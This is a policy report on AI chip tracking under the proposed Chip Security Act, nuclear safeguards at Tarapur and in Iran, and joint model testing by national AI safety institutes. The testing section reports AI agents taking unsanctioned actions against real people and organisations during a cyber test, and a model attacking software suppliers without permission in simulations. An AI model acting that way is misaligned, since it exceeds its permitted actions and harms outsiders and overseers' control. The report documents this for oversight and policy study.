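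The private key is the other weak point. If an engineer in Shenzhen extracted it from a smuggled chip, a cheap computer in Malaysia could use it to sign replies while the chip was used in China. Nvidia already builds unique keys into its data-centre chips for other security purposes, and designs the chips so that the keys never leave them. It is hard to judge from the outside how well that would hold against a state laboratory with a few hundred smuggled samples. But a smuggler would have to extract a separate key from each chip, and a frontier developer needs huge numbers of chips.

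Even a perfect system would miss remote access, because a rented chip would answer truthfully and on time.

### Beijing's backdoor accusation

Tracking depends on two geopolitical assumptions: that buyers will accept checks run by the seller's government, and that this government will remain trustworthy to its allies. China tested the first assumption in 2025, before any tracking law existed.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July, about two weeks after the US government promised to license the H20 again. It told Nvidia to explain suspected *backdoors* in the H20, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get into a chip or control it. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips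 had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In August Nvidia told investors it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if the political obstacles cleared, but it sold about $50 million worth.

The accusation probably explains only part of that collapse. Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei, and Lutnick had annoyed Chinese officials by saying on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Without the accusation, regulators might have found another reason to discourage purchases. Still, the Chip Security Act would make the accusation much easier to believe. The June text covers advanced chips exported to any foreign country, so even H200s licensed for China could arrive with a mechanism that reported to an American server.

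Buyers with fewer alternatives, such as Singapore and Malaysia, have been more accommodating. Congress can also offer buyers easier access to chips. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms, and the 2025 draft referred to "streamlined and larger shipments" for partners. Whether this persuades buyers will depend on how good Huawei's chips become. A Brazilian ministry that can choose between American and Huawei chips may prefer the supplier that doesn't track their location, though it would also have to trust that the Chinese chips had no backdoor.

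### Using the same checks for a US-Chinese agreement

If the two governments began to cooperate and agreed to train frontier models only in declared data centres, tracking could help verify that limit. The system in the Chip Security Act would need substantial changes to do this.

Its most basic problem is that the June text's requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, and China would hardly accept an agreement that tracked only its chips. The text would also leave out Huawei's chips.

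Location checks can confirm that a declared chip is roughly where its owner says, but they cannot find a chip that nobody declared or that its owner has disconnected. To account for those chips, the parties would need a register that began at the factory, so that inspectors could notice when chips went missing. The June text allows but does not require Commerce to record each exported chip's location and user. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a treaty later.

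Precision is another difficulty, because a treaty might allow a chip in one building and forbid it in the next, and a single millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. A server inside the data centre would locate chips more precisely, but an inspector with the access to install one could count the chips instead.

Location also doesn't show what a chip is doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send timed cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might fail to answer in time. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, which makes the idea easier for a secretive developer to accept. An early version of the Chip Security Act would have had Commerce study ways to verify chips' workloads, but the June text leaves that out.

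### Who holds the keys

A buyer who worries about tracking needs to know who can change the chip's software. The private key that signs replies only identifies the chip. A separate key, which usually belongs to the manufacturer, authorises new *firmware*, the basic software that runs the hardware. Whoever controls the firmware key could send an update that turns a chip that only reports its location into one that shuts down on command. A promise that the chip only reports its location is therefore about as reliable as the controls on that key.

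The US government has tried dividing keys before. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decode them. The plan split each decoding key between two agencies so that neither could listen alone, but both agencies were American, so the split did nothing to reassure foreign buyers. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law. Checking a location is far less intrusive than decoding a call, but this history suggests that dividing keys within one government will not persuade people who distrust that government.

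A US-Chinese system would need both governments to approve each update, and it would need hardware that both could inspect. Providing that hardware is harder than sharing keys because a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and no inspector could rule out a small malicious circuit among them. Reading the source code would not help if the circuit bypassed it.

Researchers have therefore looked at putting the trusted functions in a separate, simpler part. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auditable "guarantee processor" that would monitor an AI chip from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The design would be open source, so each side could study it. Because a monitoring chip does not have to be fast, the parties could make it with older equipment that both countries have. They could also make more than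 they needed, let each side choose some at random to take apart, and install the rest. A party that planted a malicious circuit would then run a high risk of being caught.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification that would be used together. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. If one side came to suspect the chips, it could still rely on the other layers. The paper cautions that some of the technology does not exist yet and that nobody has tested other parts under serious attack. The approach therefore needs some years of research, whereas Fleet Intelligence is already on sale.

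The new hardware could also enforce an agreement's rules automatically, rather than only show whether a country is complying, a distinction Aarne and Petrie (2025) draw in a companion paper on international security. Automatic enforcement protects better against cheating, but it also gives whoever can change the rules power over every chip in the system.

| | Checks run by the seller | Shared reporting | Shared enforcement |
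|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises new firmware? | The American manufacturer | Both governments together | Both governments, or a larger group |
| What can the buyer's side inspect? | Whatever the manufacturer publishes | The code and random samples of the monitoring device | The same, and the rules the device enforces |
| Who runs the servers? | The manufacturer or BIS | An international body, or each side in parallel | An international body |
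| What happens if cooperation ends? | The chip runs on; the owner can block the signals | The chip runs on; the parties lose sight of it | The chip may stop when its last permission expires |

An international body could run the servers if manufacturers gave it their lists of public keys and the chips accepted its challenges. It would not need private keys, so a thief who broke into its offices could not impersonate a chip. The country hosting a server could slow its traffic and cause false alarms, but it could not make a distant chip seem near without moving the server or stealing keys. Two rivals could therefore accept an operator they only partly trusted, as long as inspectors could visit the servers.

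The end of cooperation matters most for enforcement. If chips needed a new permission every month, signed by both Washington and Beijing, either government could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Each might want this power, but neither could accept the other having it. Shared reporting is more plausible between rivals, because a government that withdraws loses information but can still use its chips.

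### What an ally would fear

Allies have their own reasons to worry about a remote shut-off. In March 2025, after Washington paused military aid to Ukraine, European commentators asked whether the United States could disable Europe's F-35 fighters. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a kill switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, argued that curbs on his country's Starshield satellite network were hampering its drone defences, and that SpaceX, which runs the network, denied slowing it down. After the American threats over Greenland, Denmark might reasonably ask what would happen to its hospitals' computers in another dispute with the United States.

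CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an early draft of the Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that could disable chips without due process. The June 2026 wording is weaker. Under it, nothing in the measure should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or *geofencing*, which makes a device work only in approved places. But the wording does not forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch, and the same passage preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

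Commerce could also expand the list of countries where chips are not supposed to be. The June text defines a destination of concern as any country under a US arms embargo or "any other country determined by the Secretary". The Secretary could use the second category to add an ally without a vote in Congress.

Some of the bill's supporters do want chips that can be blocked from working. Foster's original plan in 2025 combined tracking with a rule that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. According to Newsroom America, Foster now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a system to verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would be a strong measure against smuggling, but it would also let Washington stop any licensed chip abroad from operating by declining to renew its licence.

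The simplest way to remove the fear is to have no electronic link. Danish officials could audit Danish data centres and send Washington the results, if the Commerce Department accepted their word. Where the United States insisted on signals, chips could be designed to install only firmware that their owners had approved. But smugglers could then block updates that fixed flaws in the tracking software.

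Shared control could avoid both problems. Suppose five governments each held part of the firmware key, and an update needed any four of them. The United States could not disable Danish chips on its own, and a smuggler could not block a repair. If one government left, the other four could still issue updates. Requiring all five would give each a veto, which one angry member could use to block every repair. Shared control would suit allies better than the United States and China, because a majority of two parties requires both to agree.

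These designs only guarantee that computers already installed stay on. They can't force Nvidia to sell Denmark spare parts or its next generation of chips.

### How tracking fares when relations change

Congress has to approve tracking only once, but the system needs the manufacturer to cooperate every day and every data centre to keep its connection open. Smugglers will not cooperate, but the system partly allows for this, because BIS will know where to start investigating when a chip stops responding.

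A data centre can end the checks in seconds by blocking the signals, and its government could order it to. Commerce could waive the requirements with 30 days' notice to Congress if it found that they were hurting American competitiveness and national security and that its other export powers had not fixed the problem. When a sponsor leaves, the keys stay in the chips, and whoever kept the record of last known positions still has it. The June text does not require Commerce to give the host country a copy of the record.

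The tracking system can also serve the opposite political purpose. A signed reply that helps BIS find a smuggled chip can also help an honest buyer show that it has kept to its licence. With different firmware, the same connection could carry an order to shut the chip down. The inspections that nuclear suppliers attach to reactor sales have combined reassurance and control in the same way.

If the United States and China began to cooperate, sellers could still run checks on licensed H200s, as long as Beijing let Chinese companies accept them. But these checks could not verify a limit that applied to both countries until the two governments had negotiated new keys, new servers and what the checks would cover.

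If the alliance split, American signals would continue only as long as each ally allowed them. Audits by the ally's own officials could continue, as could shared reporting if the members had set it up beforehand. After the split, the United States would have little reason to give an ally part of the firmware key.

If relations with China broke down, tracking would still be workable in Singapore or Malaysia, where BIS needs it most. Inside China, owners would block the signals, and BIS would have only each chip's last confirmed position, which would be out of date as soon as the chip was moved.

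## Nuclear safeguards after supplier and customer fell out

Nuclear exporters have also had to plan for customers turning hostile, because a reactor can run for decades and buyer and seller may fall out in that time. Their solution was to have a third party do the inspections. The United States supplied reactors to India and Iran in the 1960s and later refused both countries fuel, but international inspectors kept visiting for decades.

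### Item-specific safeguards

*Safeguards* are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Most countries accept them on all their nuclear material, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 requires. *Item-specific safeguards*, an older kind, cover only the material, facilities and other items that an agreement specifies, by the IAEA's definition. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, still have such agreements, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*.

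Suppose a country imports one reactor under such an agreement and builds another itself. Inspectors may enter the imported reactor and track the plutonium it produces, but they have no right to see the one the country built. The country owes this access to the agency, so the obligation need not end when the seller stops selling.

### Tarapur

The United States and India signed an agreement on 8 August 1963 for a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, with two General Electric reactors. For 30 years the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, and India would use no other fuel there. American officials could visit, take their own measurements and, if India broke the terms, demand the equipment back. India stated in the agreement that it accepted checks on the reactors themselves only because they would run solely on American fuel.

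On 27 January 1971 the agency took over the inspections under the three-way agreement in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). It acquired the American inspection rights, and the United States suspended its own for as long as the agency's applied. The first inventory listed the two reactors and 598 fuel elements, with about 83 tonnes of uranium recorded to the nearest gram. The agreement's weak point was that it would end when the 1963 agreement did, and any of the three parties could leave earlier with six months' notice.

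India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use CIRUS peacefully, but no international inspectors checked, and India called the explosion peaceful. According to *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* (Sarkar, 2019), by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that American material might have played a part.

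Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states could now keep buying American reactors and fuel only if the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected all their peaceful nuclear activities. India refused, arguing that the new law could not change its 1963 agreement with the United States.

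In May 1980 American regulators declined to license about 40 tonnes of fuel for Tarapur, but President Carter overruled them. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he reasoned that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement and so freed India from its obligations, including its obligation not to reprocess American fuel. That fear was reasonable, given India's reservation of 1963. The Senate fell two votes short of blocking the sale. American supply then ended, with two shipments made after the 1978 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said that only one of two shipments had arrived.

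Rao described the negotiations that followed in a Rajya Sabha debate, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). In July 1982 the United States proposed that France replace it as supplier and that everything else, including the safeguards, stay the same. France then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, and India refused. The two countries still reached a deal, which ThePrint dates to November, and French fuel arrived the following May.

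The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief written about nine years before the 1993 deadline, said that India claimed the right to use the station's plutonium for any purpose after that date, including weapons. The brief urged Washington to have France suspend deliveries until India gave way.

The 1963 agreement expired on 24 October 1993, and the safeguards agreement expired with it. IAEA's *Accord avec le Gouvernement indien relatif à l'application de garanties* (1994) records that India had written to the agency in August, offering to continue the safeguards voluntarily. Two exchanges of letters covered the gap until a new agreement took effect on 1 March 1994. That agreement, published as IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994), leaves out the United States and lasts until safeguards have ended on every listed item or both parties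 agree to stop. It also forbids using the material for "any nuclear explosive device", whereas the 1971 agreement had forbidden only military uses, which left room to argue that a bomb was peaceful.

India probably volunteered because it planned to run Tarapur for many more years and needed foreign fuel, which China and later Russia supplied. It also gave up little, because it had other reactors, closed to inspectors, that could make plutonium for weapons. India tested weapons in May 1998 while Tarapur was still under safeguards. The arrangement kept American equipment out of the weapons programme but did not stop the programme.

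### The reversal of 2005 to 2008

On 18 July 2005 President Bush announced that he would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India, including fuel for Tarapur. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities and to put the civilian ones under safeguards. Because the 1978 condition was in a statute, Bush needed Congress to act, and it passed a law in December 2006 allowing waivers and another in October 2008 approving the deal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States had created in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from some of its export rules in September 2008. The agreement took effect that December.

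The agency extended the kind of inspection it had already been doing at Tarapur to more sites. Safeguards, which had earlier come with a restriction, became a condition for lifting one. The agency's separate agreement for Tarapur's material seems to have eventually become unnecessary. IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (2017) records that the two sides suspended it from 30 June 2016, when a broader agreement had been in force for seven years.

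With 1980 in mind, India obtained American support for a strategic fuel reserve, and its foreign secretary claimed a right to stock enough fuel to last the reactors' whole lives. American officials denied that the promise of support was legally binding or would protect India if it tested another weapon.

### The Tehran research reactor

The United States supplied Iran, then an ally under the shah, with a small research reactor in Tehran. It started up in 1967, fueled with weapons-grade uranium and under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. Iran joined the NPT in 1970, and from 1974 a broader safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, whoever had supplied it.

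After Iran's 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor. Argentina agreed in 1987 to convert the reactor to use uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent, and delivered about 116 kilograms of this uranium in 1993. Inspections continued under the new government and with the new supplier.

Safeguards did not catch everything Iran did at the Tehran Research Reactor. In November 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that Iran had secretly irradiated uranium there around 1990 and separated a little plutonium from it. When the reactor's Argentine fuel ran low and talks on a replacement failed, Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent in February 2010, saying the reactor needed the fuel. Enrichment to that level is most of the work of reaching weapons grade, so critics suspected a pretext. Whether or not they were right, the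 shortage of foreign fuel gave Iran a civilian justification for developing a dangerous capability.

### Inspectors and the wars of 2025 and 2026

Iran had already stopped allowing the extra monitoring it accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal, but ordinary inspections continued until Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the bombing, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming cooperation. UN News (2025) reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, still considered the safeguards agreement legally binding.

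Iran Daily's *Iran confirms IAEA inspections of nuclear sites last week* reported that by November inspectors had visited several sites, including the Tehran research reactor. By late February 2026 they had been to nearly every undamaged facility at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, but Iran kept the bombed sites closed.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the next three months inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant, according to The Pioneer's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's been unable to inspect Iranian facilities*. In June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, announced that inspectors would return. Iran's foreign ministry said the next day that it had no plan to let them into the bombed sites (Naharnet's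 *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear* (2026)). In August Iran's atomic energy chief demanded an agreed protocol for inspections in wartime conditions (Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026)).

Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA would normally check such material every month but has not been able to since the strikes. Four Western governments told its board in November 2026 that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to the Associated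 Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### What lasted and what did not

The legal duty lasted, though its strength depends on the wording of each agreement. India cannot leave its 1994 agreement without the agency's consent. Iran's agreement binds it only while it belongs to the NPT, which a member can leave with three months' notice. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it had a "firm commitment" to resume inspections once conditions allowed. That promise is easy to make, but it means Iran is disputing when inspectors may return and does not deny their right to do so.

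The agency also kept its records, so inspectors know they are looking for 440.9 kilograms of nuclear material, although the figure doesn't help them locate it.

The inspectors' independence mattered most in Tehran in November 2025. The United States had bombed Iran five months earlier and could hardly have sent its own officials to check a reactor there, but Iran let the agency's inspectors in. Iran did not fully trust them, though. The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked, and Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext. A year later, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the agency about keeping Iranian information confidential.

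The United States lost its leverage after it stopped selling fuel, because it had little left to withhold and France and Argentina replaced it as suppliers. Inspectors' access also proved fragile, because the host country has to allow each visit. The IAEA's board can demand compliance, but only 19 of its 35 members backed a resolution on Iran in November 2025, with China and Russia opposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

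Bushehr, the one plant that inspectors still visit, runs on Russian fuel. Iran may allow inspections there because Russia expects them, or because the plant is undamaged. Inspectors have not visited other undamaged sites since February, which slightly favours the first explanation.

Tarapur's safeguards were therefore workable without a new agreement during the American cut-off, when inspections continued, but not in 1993, when the safeguards survived only because India chose to negotiate.

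### From reactors to chips

| | Reactor and fuel | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number to track | Two reactors and 598 fuel elements on Tarapur's first list | Perhaps tens of millions for the largest training run by 2030 |
| Ease of moving | A reactor stays where its builders put it | A small truck can carry a useful number |
| Useful life | Decades | A few years near the frontier |
| Continuing needs | New fuel | Spare parts and software updates |
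| Product | Plutonium, which inspectors can measure | AI models, which anyone holding them can copy |

Inspectors could inspect data centres, since they could not visit every chip. A building with a hundred thousand chips and its own power lines is nearly as hard to move as a reactor. India's 1994 agreement covers any facility for as long as it holds listed material, and a chip agreement could cover any data centre while it holds listed chips. The 1994 agreement also lets India withdraw material if it puts an equal amount of the same type under safeguards. A similar clause would let operators replace broken chips without asking permission each time.

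The 1971 transfer of inspection rights is also worth copying. BIS now does its own checks abroad, which an ally could refuse during a dispute. If an international body held those rights, and the American ones were suspended while it did, Denmark or Malaysia could quarrel with Washington and still admit the inspectors. But no such body exists for chips, and the parties would have to create it while they were still on good terms. They should also tie the duty to admit inspectors to the chips' working life instead of the sales agreement, to avoid a repeat of 1993.

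Chips soon become obsolete, so such a duty would commit a buyer for only a few years and be easier to accept. It would also be easier to escape, because a country that switched to Huawei would soon be doing its most advanced work on chips that no agreement covered, whereas India needed the same two reactors for decades. A chip seller also has less leverage after delivery than a fuel seller, since an installed chip keeps working without new supplies.

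The rule that lets inspectors follow a reactor's plutonium has no good equivalent for AI. A matching rule would cover every model trained on inspected chips, but a copied model may carry no sign of which chips it was trained on.

A gap in inspections would also affect AI differently from nuclear material. Iran's missing uranium will be just as dangerous in twenty years, while chips that disappeared in 2026 would be of little use at the frontier by the early 2030s. But a developer might need only a few months of hidden computing to train a dangerous model, so inspectors who returned after a year and a half could be too late.

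War is also the hardest case for safeguards on chips. A register of data centres could also be used as a list of targets, so a government that expects an attack has a reason to withhold it. The parties could agree in advance on who may see the register and how inspectors would return to a damaged site. Iran is asking for rules on inspecting damaged sites now, after two rounds of bombing, when neither side has much reason to trust the other's draft.

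## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

Most government institutes that test AI models have no legal right of access to them, whereas nuclear inspectors have a legal right to enter the plants their agreements cover, even when the host government keeps them out. The institutes can test a model before its release only if its developer agrees and the developer's own government does not object. A network with ten members is trying to settle how these tests should work. In autumn 2026 the US government interrupted British access to American models, which showed how much of this work depends on Washington.

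### What the institutes share

Test methods are the easiest thing to share. The British institute published Inspect, its software for running tests, in April 2024 and has released several more tools since (AI Security Institute, *Updates on AISI's work*). Anyone can download them, including a laboratory in Beijing, so sharing them requires hardly any trust. The contents of some tests are more sensitive. Questions about biological weapons can teach readers about those weapons, and a developer who obtains the questions in any test can train a model to pass it.

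Sharing unpublished findings requires more trust. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. It would still withhold hazardous datasets and details of *jailbreaks* (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An ally that sees the full findings learns how to get round the safeguards on another country's model. Exchanging staff carries a similar risk, because visitors keep what they have learned when they go home.

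Access to unreleased models takes the most trust. Testers can work over the internet without holding a copy of the model, but they may get a more dangerous version than customers do. The British institute switches off some safety filters, because testers can't tell whether a model could have fulfilled a request it refused. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026). A developer therefore has to trust the testers' competence as well as their intentions. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has published a matrix of levels of outside access and their risks.

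Britain and the United States agreed to share all four in April 2024. By the end of that year, their institutes had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was less capable at cyberattacks than the leading American models.

### From safety to measurement

Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met a year later in San Francisco. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

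The members soon began running joint exercises, partly to find out why institutes got different scores when testing the same model. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, and the second tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. Anyone could download these models, so no member had to share a company's secrets with another. A third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

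The two leading institutes were renamed in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, the same month that Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and the Commerce Department, which runs it, said the center would also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls these changes a sharp turn and concludes that both bodies now deal only with security. That is too strong for the British institute, which in 2026 was still testing whether models would sabotage safety research.

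The network also changed its name after its members met in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted the removal of "safety" from the name.

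The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network. An administration hostile to foreign AI regulation can still want other countries to use American methods for measuring AI. In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST, CAISI's parent agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A fuller guide followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2.

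*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It recommends that testers first define exactly what they want to measure, then check that the test measures it, and always grade different models by the same criteria. Choosing how to question the models is harder, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. *Capability elicitation* means adjusting prompts and settings until a model performs as well as it can. The guide recommends recording each adjustment so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

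How a test is run can change its result. The British institute found that letting AI agents use more compute changed both their measured capability and how fast frontier AI appeared to be advancing. Two governments could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

The guide omits much of what a worried minister would ask about, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents' performance, measures of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also does not cover how to interpret the results. Members plan to work on agents next.

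### How Britain lost early access

The network needs only writers to produce its guide, but testing unreleased models depends on three assumptions: that allied governments will let each other test, that companies will volunteer their models, and that the United States will stay in the network. US membership matters because most of the leading developers are American.

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, attributes the controls to the Commerce Department's concern that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a later Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

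Other reports support that account but show that the disruption went further. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms two weeks after the block, so American customers had lost access too. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may be why Anthropic could not keep serving Americans. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that both models would return. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September.

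Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations on 1 September. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, it did not give the model to the British institute, the first time a developer had launched a major model without doing so. Anthropic gave no reason, but said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners. The same week, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the exclusion raised fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

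On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Sean Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

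A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

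The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American systems, and a government could reasonably want to repair those first. It is harder to believe that the policy was consistent, because the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release three weeks earlier. That test is consistent with the policy only if American officials had already finished their own review of Astra. The official's reported explanation did not mention the July incident at the British institute, which could have given Washington another reason for caution.

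Britain's clearest loss was access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not sell to the public, so the institute could not test it as an ordinary customer either. The other three models had launched before Politico's report, so British testers could still use the public versions, but the request put at risk any special access to versions with fewer safeguards. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it is unclear whether it withheld anything.

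The institute could still study models it had already received. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Three days later it described new security measures for its own tests, which was sensible while the US government was questioning foreign access.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The request may have been older than Politico's report. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher also writes that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of a White House order. If so, the order came more than three weeks before anyone reported it. Alternatively, Anthropic could have withheld the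 model before any order, to avoid repeating the trouble of June.

The reversal allowed American companies to share models with Britain but did not require them to. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described developers as able to give early access without running afoul of the administration. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) had already described the government dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The first two premises are therefore more closely linked than they appear, because companies can volunteer only what the US government allows.

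Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had predicted a worse outcome for Britain. McBride argued that Washington increasingly sees its AI lead as a security asset, so it could see a British-led network that relies on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against the strongest version of that view, since an American government determined to shut allies out would not have changed its position so soon. Lobbying brought about the reversal, however, and Britain obtained no published commitment that would prevent a repeat. Countries with less influence in Washington would probably wait longer for an answer.

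### What older scientific exchanges left behind

Rivals have shared more sensitive knowledge than joint AI testing would involve. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union dissolved, the directors of the American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. Their scientists began joint physics experiments the next year. They then worked on the more urgent problem of securing Russian plutonium and uranium, which was kept in poorly guarded buildings where some of the guards and accountants had gone unpaid. American money and advice helped Russia install fences, sensors and accounting systems.

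Joint nuclear security work continued long after relations soured, partly because both sides feared a theft of nuclear material. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended much of the scientific cooperation, and late that year Russia ended most of the joint security work on its territory. The equipment and trained staff stayed, but Americans could no longer check how well Russia maintained them. Veterans of the work from both countries published a joint history, *Doomed to Cooperate*, in 2016. Many of them had stayed friends, but their friendships did not restore access to the sites.

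The US-Chinese laboratory programme was smaller and shorter. From the mid-1990s, weapons scientists from the two countries discussed arms-control verification and the protection of nuclear material. In July 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for guarding and accounting for such material at an institute near Beijing. The programme then stopped amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs, which the Cox committee's 1999 report made famous. The programme dealt with security rather than weapon design, but American politicians were unwilling to make that distinction. It left behind the demonstration system and some people who knew how to work together. The governments later resumed nuclear security work through civilian agencies, and in March 2016 they opened a training centre in Beijing.

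The science agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in January 1979 lasted much longer. It let government agencies work together on subjects such as health, farming and energy. One of its best-known results came from a study of nearly 250,000 Chinese women, which helped show that folic acid prevents serious birth defects. The governments renewed the agreement about every five years until relations worsened. They then extended it twice, for six months each time, let it lapse in August 2024, and signed a five-year extension that December. The new version covers only basic research, leaves out critical and emerging technologies such as AI, and adds terms on data sharing and researchers' safety.

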